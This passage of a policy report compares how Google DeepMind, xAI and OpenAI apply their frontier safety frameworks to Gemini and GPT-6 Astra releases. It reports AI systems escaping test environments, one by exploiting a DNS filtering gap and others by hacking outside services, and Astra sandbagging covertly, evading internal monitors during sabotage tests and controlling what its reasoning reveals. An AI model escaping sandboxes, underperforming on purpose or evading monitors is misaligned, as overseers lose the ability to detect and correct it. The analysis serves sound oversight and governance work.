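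| 3.1 | Scores, expert assessments or other information | Safeguards; a new alert threshold if the model is far from the level and the risk is acceptable | Not specified |

In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By version 2.0, it intended only to test them regularly. It also weakened its plan for models that reach an alert threshold before safeguards are ready. Originally, it would either pause further development or deployment, or add procedures such as more precise tests. Under version 2.0, the response "may involve" a pause. Version 3.1 has no such provision, but someone in the company must still accept the remaining risk before a model that has reached a critical capability level is released to the public.

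Changing an alert threshold after a model has reached it can be reasonable. If every new model reaches the threshold and none is near the capability level it is meant to warn about, the alert no longer distinguishes between models, and staff should replace it. But the people who judge that a model is still far from that level can then change the threshold so that the next model doesn't trigger the alert, and Google DeepMind does not commit in its framework to publishing the old and new thresholds side by side.

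Google DeepMind has also taken numbers out of the levels themselves. In version 1.0, one level for AI research gave the example of algorithms improving three times as fast. In version 2.0, the example was AI progress at twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.1 mentions only progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The earlier wording also covered a model that *could* speed up research this much, but the current wording requires that the model has already done so. For cyber attacks, version 2.0 set the level at reducing the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, compared with using the AI tools of 2024. The level is now enough help to add "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

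A good argument for the new wording is that people care about harm, and making an attack ten times cheaper matters little if nobody wants to carry it out. The drawback is that, without a numeric threshold, two careful people can disagree about whether the same test results imply severe harm. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

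Version 3.1 added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and work out the setting in which it is running. A model reaches the second level if Google DeepMind cannot rule out that, without extra safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. This definition previously belonged to a Critical Capability Level, so the company now ranks the danger lower. Under version 2.0, the company planned automated monitoring of such a model's reasoning in high-stakes uses. Under version 3.0, it treated its misalignment levels as illustrations, with no rule for what risk it would accept. Under version 3.1, it must periodically assess any model that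 reaches the tracked level, including the model's use inside the company.

If staff determine that a model has reached none of the levels, its risk counts as acceptable under the framework and the model can go ahead. If it has reached a misuse level, staff must assess whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and for a critical level they must add a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. They assess the safeguards "holistically", balancing safety with innovation. They may consider that rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker protection, in which case another such model adds little risk. So although the level has a fixed baseline, rivals' weaker protection can still lower the standard at this later stage. If every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' weaker protection to justify its own.

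Under version 2.0, bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the response whenever a model reached an alert threshold. Under version 3.1, an "appropriate governance function", which the company does not name, must accept the remaining risk before a model that has reached a capability level is released to the public. The framework assigns nobody to approve the more common and more contestable decision that a model has reached an alert threshold but not the capability level. The newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels and a stricter security standard, but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

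### The Gemini models that set it off

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach Google DeepMind's cyber alert threshold, in 2025, followed by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card (2025) the company published on August 1. The company determined that neither had reached the critical level, Cyber Uplift Level 1.

Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL). Google DeepMind labels such cases "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly, a precaution much like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4. Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind later withdrew the designation. The summary in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) states that further analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met" but does not describe the analysis.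 The public needs the reasons for a reversal like this more than the reasons for the original caution, because the reversal could leave people exposed.

Gemini 3 Pro again reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind gave the model hacking challenges set at the level of an experienced professional. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind had retired its other cyber tests because they added little information.

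To interpret such scores, the company had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years. It split each attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions, and asked one or two specialists per attack what each stage had cost. It also estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. Staff then use the test results to help estimate how much cheaper the model would make a serious attack. This is a better basis for a determination than an arbitrary cut-off score, but the cost estimates could easily be wrong because so few specialists were asked about each attack.

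The result on the 13 newer challenges is the best published evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the level, but the sample is small. If the challenges were a random selection from many of similar difficulty, a model that could solve a fifth of that larger set would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. Solving a challenge from start to finish is also a demanding criterion, since a model that completes most of an attack could save a skilled criminal a lot of work. Google DeepMind kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution, which limits the damage if the determination was wrong.

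The CBRN determination for Gemini 3 Pro is harder to follow. Google DeepMind reported that the model had not even reached the alert threshold, although Deep Think had. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions called LAB-Bench and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting. The difference was that the company had moved to version 3.0 of its framework between the two determinations, which it described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

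In this report's terms, that is a reinterpretation. Google DeepMind disclosed it and kept its safeguards anyway, so it gained no obvious commercial advantage from it. It also had substantial evidence for thinking the model posed little danger:

- **Written questions.** The model's open-ended answers were mostly accurate, but offered little that was not already on the web and lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need.
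- **Expert role-play.** Specialists tried to extract help for each stage of an attack and compared it with what they could find online. They mostly gained time. On nuclear topics the answers were generally accurate and usable, but again contained little that was new.
- **Outside testers.** For chemical and biological weapons, they found that the model might save time for trained users and was of minimal, sometimes negative, use to less trained ones. For radiological and nuclear weapons, they rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second of four grades.
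- **A laboratory trial.** Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomized trial in which novices attempted physical tasks with AI models or with only the internet. Google DeepMind considered the preliminary results, which concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro and not the new model.

Staff combined all this in what the company calls a holistic, expert-led decision. The different kinds of evidence mostly agree, and the outside testers had no stake in the launch. But much of the case rests on a judgment about attackers, that saving them time is not enough to cause severe harm. If people usually abandon such projects because they take too long, faster research could matter a great deal. The published reasons also don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert threshold. Its scores suggest that it might have, and Google DeepMind could have removed the doubt by reporting the result under both versions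 of the threshold.

Google DeepMind reported that its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had stronger cyber abilities and again reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to a model card extract published by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents.

So at least four models in a row had reached the cyber alert threshold without reaching the level itself. Google DeepMind defines an alert threshold as "marginally" earlier than the level, and models were improving quickly. Perhaps staff had set the threshold too early, or the level was further off than they thought. But the company also rewrote the level halfway through this series of models, replacing the criterion of a tenfold cost reduction with one of severe harm. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining gap came from the models' limits and how much from the new definition.

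Google DeepMind's October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* assesses the model against the critical levels and, for CBRN weapons and loss of control, also against the new tracked levels. For CBRN weapons, it also covers whether the model recognized that it was being tested or underperformed on purpose. Outside testers examined the model in all three misuse areas.

Google DeepMind found that AI was automating some components of AI research, with humans still involved, but it found no significant acceleration of the whole process. This is evidence that Argon has not reached the research acceleration level, which requires AI progress as a whole to have sped up. The company is relying on knowledge of its own work, as Anthropic did with its staff surveys. It argues that this is reasonable because no outsider is likely to put more effort into automating AI research than it does. The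 argument holds for ability, but relying on the company's own work means that almost no one else can observe the evidence.

Google has since released another model, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on November 10 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The framework treats versions that come mainly from the same original training run as one model. If Carbon and Argon share a training run in this way, Google DeepMind had to do a full new assessment only if it judged that Carbon's abilities had grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

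### A score as a condition for release

xAI's Risk Management Framework, one of the twelve that METR compared, leaves less room for this kind of judgment. In the version it published in August 2025, xAI set two numeric conditions for deploying a model. The model had to be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model takes to be true and then pressures it to say something else. It also had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological or chemical weapons.

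Both numbers measure how a model behaves after xAI has trained it and added safeguards, rather than its dangerous capabilities, so a model that could explain how to make a weapon can pass by refusing to. Measuring refusals is reasonable for a model that customers can reach only through xAI's own service. Refusals offer much less protection if someone steals the weights and trains them away, so Google DeepMind tests what a model could do without its safeguards. xAI also examines capability. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) divides xAI's tests into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, which are abilities with both legitimate and harmful uses.

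The main advantage of a fixed limit is that anyone can check whether a company has kept to it. If a company says it will not release a model that lies at least half the time, then releases one with a published lying rate of 55%, readers can see that it broke its rule without working through a long argument. But the public can usually check only after release. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported results for versions that customers were already using.

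A limit can also be so loose that it hardly constrains anyone. A model that lies under pressure in 49 cases out of 100 meets xAI's condition on honesty, and few people would call it honest. The limit on restricted requests is lower, at one answer in 20, but attackers can ask more than once. If each rephrased request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time and answer others readily. A model that answers one in 20 on average could therefore still help nearly every time on a few topics.

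Even a simple numeric limit leaves some choices to staff. Suppose a model's true rate of dishonesty is 51%, just over a limit of 50%, and staff measure it on 1,000 randomly chosen questions. They would get a result below 50% about a quarter of the time. If they ran the test three times with fresh questions, they would have a 60% chance of at least one passing score. A company that wants its limit to constrain it therefore has to say beforehand which run counts and which version of the model it will test. xAI tested a near-final version of Grok 4 Fast, which is normal practice, but when a score is close to the limit, a small later change could push the released model over it. Google DeepMind also ran its main CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then did some further testing on the final version to look for changes.

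The more serious problem is that a company can train its model towards the number. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. If a model lies in 60% of the scenarios on an honesty test a few weeks before launch, engineers could try to make it more honest in general, which is difficult, or train it on a few thousand examples that resemble the test. The second method might bring the score down to 20% while the model goes on lying to customers in situations the test does not cover. This can happen even if the engineers don't intend to cheat, because training a model on examples of honesty is also a sensible way to make it honest. Finding out whether the model had become more honest in general would require new questions of a kind the engineers did not have in mind.

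Google DeepMind staff also have a reason to keep scores down, but it is weaker because reaching an alert threshold brings more work and does not by itself block a launch. They can also respond to a suspicious score by running other tests, whereas under xAI's rule a suspicious score below the limit still satisfies the condition.

A fixed numeric limit also does not bind a company that can change it. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so SpaceX now decides whether to keep xAI's limits.

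### What each design prevents and permits

xAI's design makes it hard to explain away a bad score. If the model fails, executives must delay it, improve it, change the framework or break their word, and each of these is easier to notice than a generous reading of mixed evidence. In return, the design permits any danger that the chosen tests do not measure, and it rewards the company for choosing easy limits.

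Google DeepMind's design makes it hard to ignore an early sign of danger. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer look while there is still time to prepare safeguards. Staff can also act on worries that no test captured, as they did when they could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN level. But the design also lets the company keep finding that new models have not reached a level, while it redefines both the alert threshold and the level. None of the published Gemini determinations looks unreasonable by itself, but an outsider cannot tell what result would have led to a different one. Google DeepMind could make this clear without giving up its discretion, for example by stating before the next round how many of the 13 harder hacking challenges a model would have to solve before staff presumed that it had reached the level.

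## OpenAI: indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI publishes cut-offs for many of its dangerous-capability tests along with each model's scores, so readers can often see whether a determination departs from the numbers. In August and September 2026, it made determinations about GPT-6 Astra in three areas. It found that Astra had crossed its highest threshold for cybersecurity. As a precaution, it treated Astra as having crossed the lower of two thresholds for biology. It found that Astra had crossed neither threshold for AI research. It released the model on September 3.

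### What the Safety Advisory Group may conclude

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route to such harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It must also have them while developing a Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

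OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests, each with an indicative threshold they set in advance. They can add "deep dives", which are slower investigations such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The automated results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders from different departments.

The Safety Advisory Group can determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, or it can ask for a deep dive. It may also determine that the model has not crossed it if the scalable evaluations (the automated tests) "did not cross their indicative thresholds".

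The Safety Advisory Group may clear a model when every score is below its cut-off. If every score is above, OpenAI's listed options are to find that the model has crossed the capability threshold or to investigate further. But OpenAI gives no rule for a model that exceeds two cut-offs out of four. Its list of options is also open-ended, and the determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. The group could therefore clear a model that had exceeded every cut-off if it thought the tests were bad enough. That would be a downward override, but OpenAI does not require the group to label it as one.

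The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while allowing some people to stay on. They also mean that a member who kept objecting to launches could be off the group within a year.

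The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees leadership's decisions. It can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI doesn't need the committee's approval before a launch, so directors who disagree have to step in, and they may have little time. Anthropic's old policy at least required the company to notify its board first.

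OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, it also promises to publish its reasons for deploying, with any redactions it thinks necessary. It doesn't promise to tell anyone outside the company when leadership has rejected the group's advice.

### When a rival has released a similar model

OpenAI may lower its safeguards, though not its determinations, in response to another developer's release. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then reduce its own requirements in that area if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI must also publish information to support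 that last claim.

The argument, as with Google DeepMind's similar allowance, is that another such model adds little risk. OpenAI's third condition prevents two developers that both follow the rule from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But a single careless company could still lead all the others to lower their standards to just above its own. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk has risen, and the condition that it has not gets easier to meet as dangerous models become more common.

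Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. This provision is less conspicuous but may matter more. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to it, so a rival's release could make the group more lenient without any public acknowledgement. For Astra, OpenAI based its public argument on the strength of its own safeguards.

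### Cybersecurity: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks (zero-day exploits) without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A hardened system has extra defences that make its flaws difficult to exploit.

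On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It also told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

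This was a precautionary designation, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic never resolved its doubt about Opus 4, but OpenAI kept testing and reached a finding 25 days later. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the last two tests are from Irregular, an outside security company.

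| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Work out how programs operate without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to what OpenAI uses around its models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

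Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated this result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published flaw. Staff built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

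OpenAI published no cut-off for Critical on any of these tests. It had also retired the two tests it used for the High level because models had saturated them. Without a cut-off, the finding cannot count as an override in either direction. It depended on judgment, and mostly on the results when OpenAI's own experts tested Astra on real products.

They chose a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. Astra received a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and it could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the official release's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.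 In the kernel test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an unknown flaw into an attack that gained full control from an ordinary user account.

Irregular's results were less alarming. Astra found unknown flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results could have supported an argument for keeping the model at High. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has published evidence of success against only two.

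OpenAI's finding still looks right. Breaking into a hardened browser shows that a model has the ability, but a failed attempt shows only that it did not succeed with the time and tools it had, so OpenAI treats its own test results as a lower bound on ability. The two sets of results are also compatible, since Astra may be able to defeat some hardened targets but not others, and the companies may not mean quite the same thing by "hardened". OpenAI chose a loose, cautious reading of the word "many", which committed it to more expensive safeguards. Delays and stricter filters are costly, which weakens the cynical objection that calling a product critically powerful is also good advertising.

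### Biology: a precautionary High

OpenAI had used precautionary designations in biology for more than a year. In June 2025 it described how it would prepare for models near the High threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent under High safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice create such a threat. It did the same with GPT-5 in August.

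For Astra, OpenAI relied mainly on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Astra refused to answer many of the questions because OpenAI had trained it not to help with dangerous work. To avoid mistaking refusals for ignorance, staff also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Basis of the cut-off | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
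| Virology troubleshooting | Roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs with the adjustment and two without it. The result that changed was on the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16, and the adjustment counts those refusals as correct, raising the score to 54. Astra would have needed to get ten of the 16 right to reach the cut-off. It got 86% of the 44 questions it answered right, so it would probably have managed this, and the adjustment seems fair.

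OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, but said further laboratory studies might change this. The framework has no rule for a result of three out of four, so the Safety Advisory Group could have asked for a deep dive and waited. It chose the cautious option, which was also convenient because OpenAI already had High safeguards for biology from its earlier models.

OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, because models may have saturated them. Saturation is more plausible for tacit knowledge than for TroubleshootingBench, where Astra scored 63.5% even with every refusal counted in its favour. TroubleshootingBench can probably still distinguish between models, unless many of its questions are faulty. If OpenAI dropped both tests without replacing them, the next model with Astra's abilities would exceed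 only one of the two remaining cut-offs, the same problem as with Heron and ProtocolQA.

### Biology: four new tests for Critical

A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. OpenAI kept one of its three earlier tests for this level and added three new ones, for a total of four. In each, the model must predict the results of real experiments that stand in for more dangerous work. The table shows Astra's best result, in some cases from a version trained not to refuse.

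| What the model predicts | Cut-off | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | – | 12.58 |

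Astra reached none of the cut-offs, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This follows the framework, which lets the Safety Advisory Group clear a model whose scores are all below their cut-offs. However, the reliability of that conclusion depends on how well the cut-offs were chosen.

OpenAI calls all four cut-offs preliminary and admits that setting them was difficult for the three new tests. It drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts for those three, and also used a statistical baseline for the last one. The framework calls for cut-offs fixed in advance. According to the system card, OpenAI had been working to replace its old tests before it began testing Astra, but the card does not say when staff settled the new cut-offs or whether they had already seen any scores. The timing matters less for the High tests, whose cut-offs come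 from the performance of human experts.

If staff did choose the new cut-offs after seeing results, the timing probably made little difference. Astra scored well below the cut-offs on the three new tests, so moderately lower ones would have led to the same conclusion. It came closer on the gene therapy test, but did no better there than Sol. The more worrying possibility is that nobody yet knows what score a dangerous model would get. If so, a cut-off of 0.60 is as arbitrary as one of 0.40, whenever staff chose it. OpenAI could address the first problem by publishing the dates and the experts' individual answers, but only more research can address the second.

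The tests also cover only a small part of the threshold. OpenAI lists five obstacles that a would-be attacker faces at this level: having the idea, designing something new, laboratory work, the practical operation, and automating the laboratory. All four tests concern design. Testing only design is defensible if an attacker needs a new design, because a model that cannot help with a necessary step has not made the attack possible. But the second way of reaching Critical also includes making a known, regulated threat without human intervention, which might not require a new design.

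SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra separately and found gains on tasks where the model works by itself with software tools. Astra was one of the first models SecureBio had tested that could produce workable protein designs within the limits of the task. These results suggest that Astra improved more at design than the prediction tests show, though they don't contradict OpenAI's conclusion.

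Low scores also count as evidence only if the model was trying. OpenAI tested how well it could detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by telling Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra were to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was following testers' instructions, this result is not evidence that it underperformed on the biology tests. Still, the framework calls for either testing methods that overcome sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of the model's capability. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper estimate for a model that openly declines to answer, but not for one that gives wrong answers on purpose.

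One of the retired tests shows how hard it is to interpret a low score. Astra had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, and it scored 0.0%. Random guessing should be right about a fifth of the time, so the zero probably reflects how Astra approached the task and not what it knew about proteins. OpenAI also noticed that some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test software, which included "single_true", that each set contained only one right answer.

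### AI self-improvement: an intern or an engineer

A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would include a superhuman research agent, or OpenAI being able to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

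OpenAI determined that Astra had not reached High. That same month, it announced in its post *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern".

OpenAI ran five tests of research skill but compared only one of them with an indicative threshold for High. This test consists of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which OpenAI reported was below the threshold. Because the sample is small, Astra's true success rate could be between about 63% and 88%, assuming these bugs are typical of the ones researchers meet. In the other four tests, Astra optimized code for OpenAI's own hardware, sped up the training of a small language model, improved existing models through further training, and entered data science competitions. It beat Sol at training the small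 model, though OpenAI pointed out that this does not show it could run the company's largest training projects.

The best case for OpenAI's determination is that an intern can do much less than a mid-career engineer. An intern can be useful on well-defined jobs and still need someone else to choose the job, notice when it has gone wrong and decide what to do next. Even at fixing bugs, which is a well-defined job, Astra failed about a fifth of the time. No test showed it doing what a good engineer does over several months. On this view, both statements from September describe Astra accurately, and OpenAI could have exaggerated its progress but didn't.

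The case against starts from the wording of the threshold, which concerns the model's effect on researchers, not the job it is compared to. Many copies of an intern-level model, running all night at low cost, might help a researcher as much as one good engineer would, even though no single copy has an engineer's judgment. None of the five tests measures this. OpenAI is well placed to find out because it can observe how its researchers use Astra and how much faster their projects go. Anthropic's staff surveys had serious flaws, but they at least covered what its threshold described.

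OpenAI also used a different standard of proof for self-improvement. In August it acted on the cybersecurity threshold because it could not rule out that a model had crossed it, and in biology it took precautions after mixed results. For self-improvement, one score below one cut-off was enough to clear Astra. Designating Astra as High as a precaution would have required little extra, since the framework's only specific requirement at that level is High security controls, which Astra needed anyway. But OpenAI also wrote in the framework that by the time a model reached High, it would need to have made significant progress towards the safety research and security required for Critical. A finding that Astra had reached High would have raised the question of whether OpenAI had made that progress.

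The published evidence shows that OpenAI tested whether Astra had some of an engineer's skills, then answered a different question about how much the company's research had sped up. This doesn't establish that OpenAI was wrong.

### What "halt further development" meant in practice

If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 describes safeguards in detail only for the High level. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level while version 2 was still in force.

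By then OpenAI was already dealing with a July accident in which some of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not involved. The table shows what OpenAI stopped and what it allowed to continue.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What continued or resumed |
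|---|---|---|
| July, after the incident | Running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Work that passed a case-by-case review |
| August 7 | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra work that did |
| August 18 | Its largest planned training run was still on hold | Smaller training runs and tests |
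| August 28 | Some small experimental runs were still on hold | A large training run that OpenAI had paused |
| September 1–3 | – | OpenAI found that Astra was Critical, then released it |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Path to Astra* explains that the two-week pause in this training followed the Hugging Face incident, so the threshold did not cause it. The August 7 determination only made OpenAI stop some of its work on Astra until that work met stricter rules.

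OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes those rules. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work in which Astra runs code, and it monitored every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company admitted that the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

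On OpenAI's account, it did what the framework calls for. It specified stronger controls, stopped work that fell short of them, and resumed each piece of work once it complied. OpenAI could add that the instruction to halt applies only to models that have reached Critical, and that the controls were in place by the time it determined, on September 1, that Astra had. By the release, it also had evidence that its safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial requests for forbidden help with hacking, against 59% for Sol, not counting the separate systems that block harmful answers. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure when their assigned task was too hard, Sol tried to 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

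A stricter reader would answer that "halt further development" means stopping, and that OpenAI continued some Astra work while it was still writing the requirements. In mid-August it had only "started implementing" them. If the instruction applies only after a formal finding, as the argument about dates holds, a company can keep developing a model while it cannot rule out that the model is Critical, which is when it understands the danger least. The framework's more general rule applies even without a finding, and requires extra safeguards for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

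The lack of a written standard is harder to defend. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but readers cannot compare them with a Critical standard because OpenAI's framework had not published one. The company in effect wrote the requirements while building the safeguards, then decided that the safeguards met them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treated the August announcement as an admission that OpenAI's framework was out of date. OpenAI said, more gently, that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

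The system card also gives reasons to doubt the safeguards. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which is part of what the monitors read. In tests where OpenAI told it to sabotage code, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. The UK's AISI found that Astra has abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but did not have time to finish testing the model working with tools. OpenAI replied that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. That is reassuring about the model's usual behavior, but the monitors are needed for the cases where it does break restrictions.

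OpenAI's handling of the instruction is best described as a reinterpretation. It took "halt" to mean stopping whatever did not meet the new rules, and "specified" to mean written in internal requirements and blog posts. Both readings are possible, and OpenAI was open about most of what it did. However, it never said that it was choosing the less demanding reading, or why it had still not updated the framework when the situation the framework was meant for arose.

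### The second pause and the changes of November 2026

On September 20, less than three weeks after the release, an AI agent that OpenAI was using for an information-search task got around the limits of its test environment. It reached a public chatbot by exploiting a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. An alarm went off within 15 minutes. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models, but not ChatGPT or its paid services for developers, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one.

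A few days later OpenAI delayed the next version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorized.

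OpenAI's capability thresholds do not explain either decision. Critical is the highest level in the framework, so once Astra had reached it, a stronger successor had no further cybersecurity threshold to cross. GPT-6.1 differed from GPT-6 in its behaviour, and OpenAI held it back by judgment alone. This is a good example of a developer using discretion to be cautious, but it also means that OpenAI's most important decisions about its newest models now depend on a "bar" that its framework does not set out.

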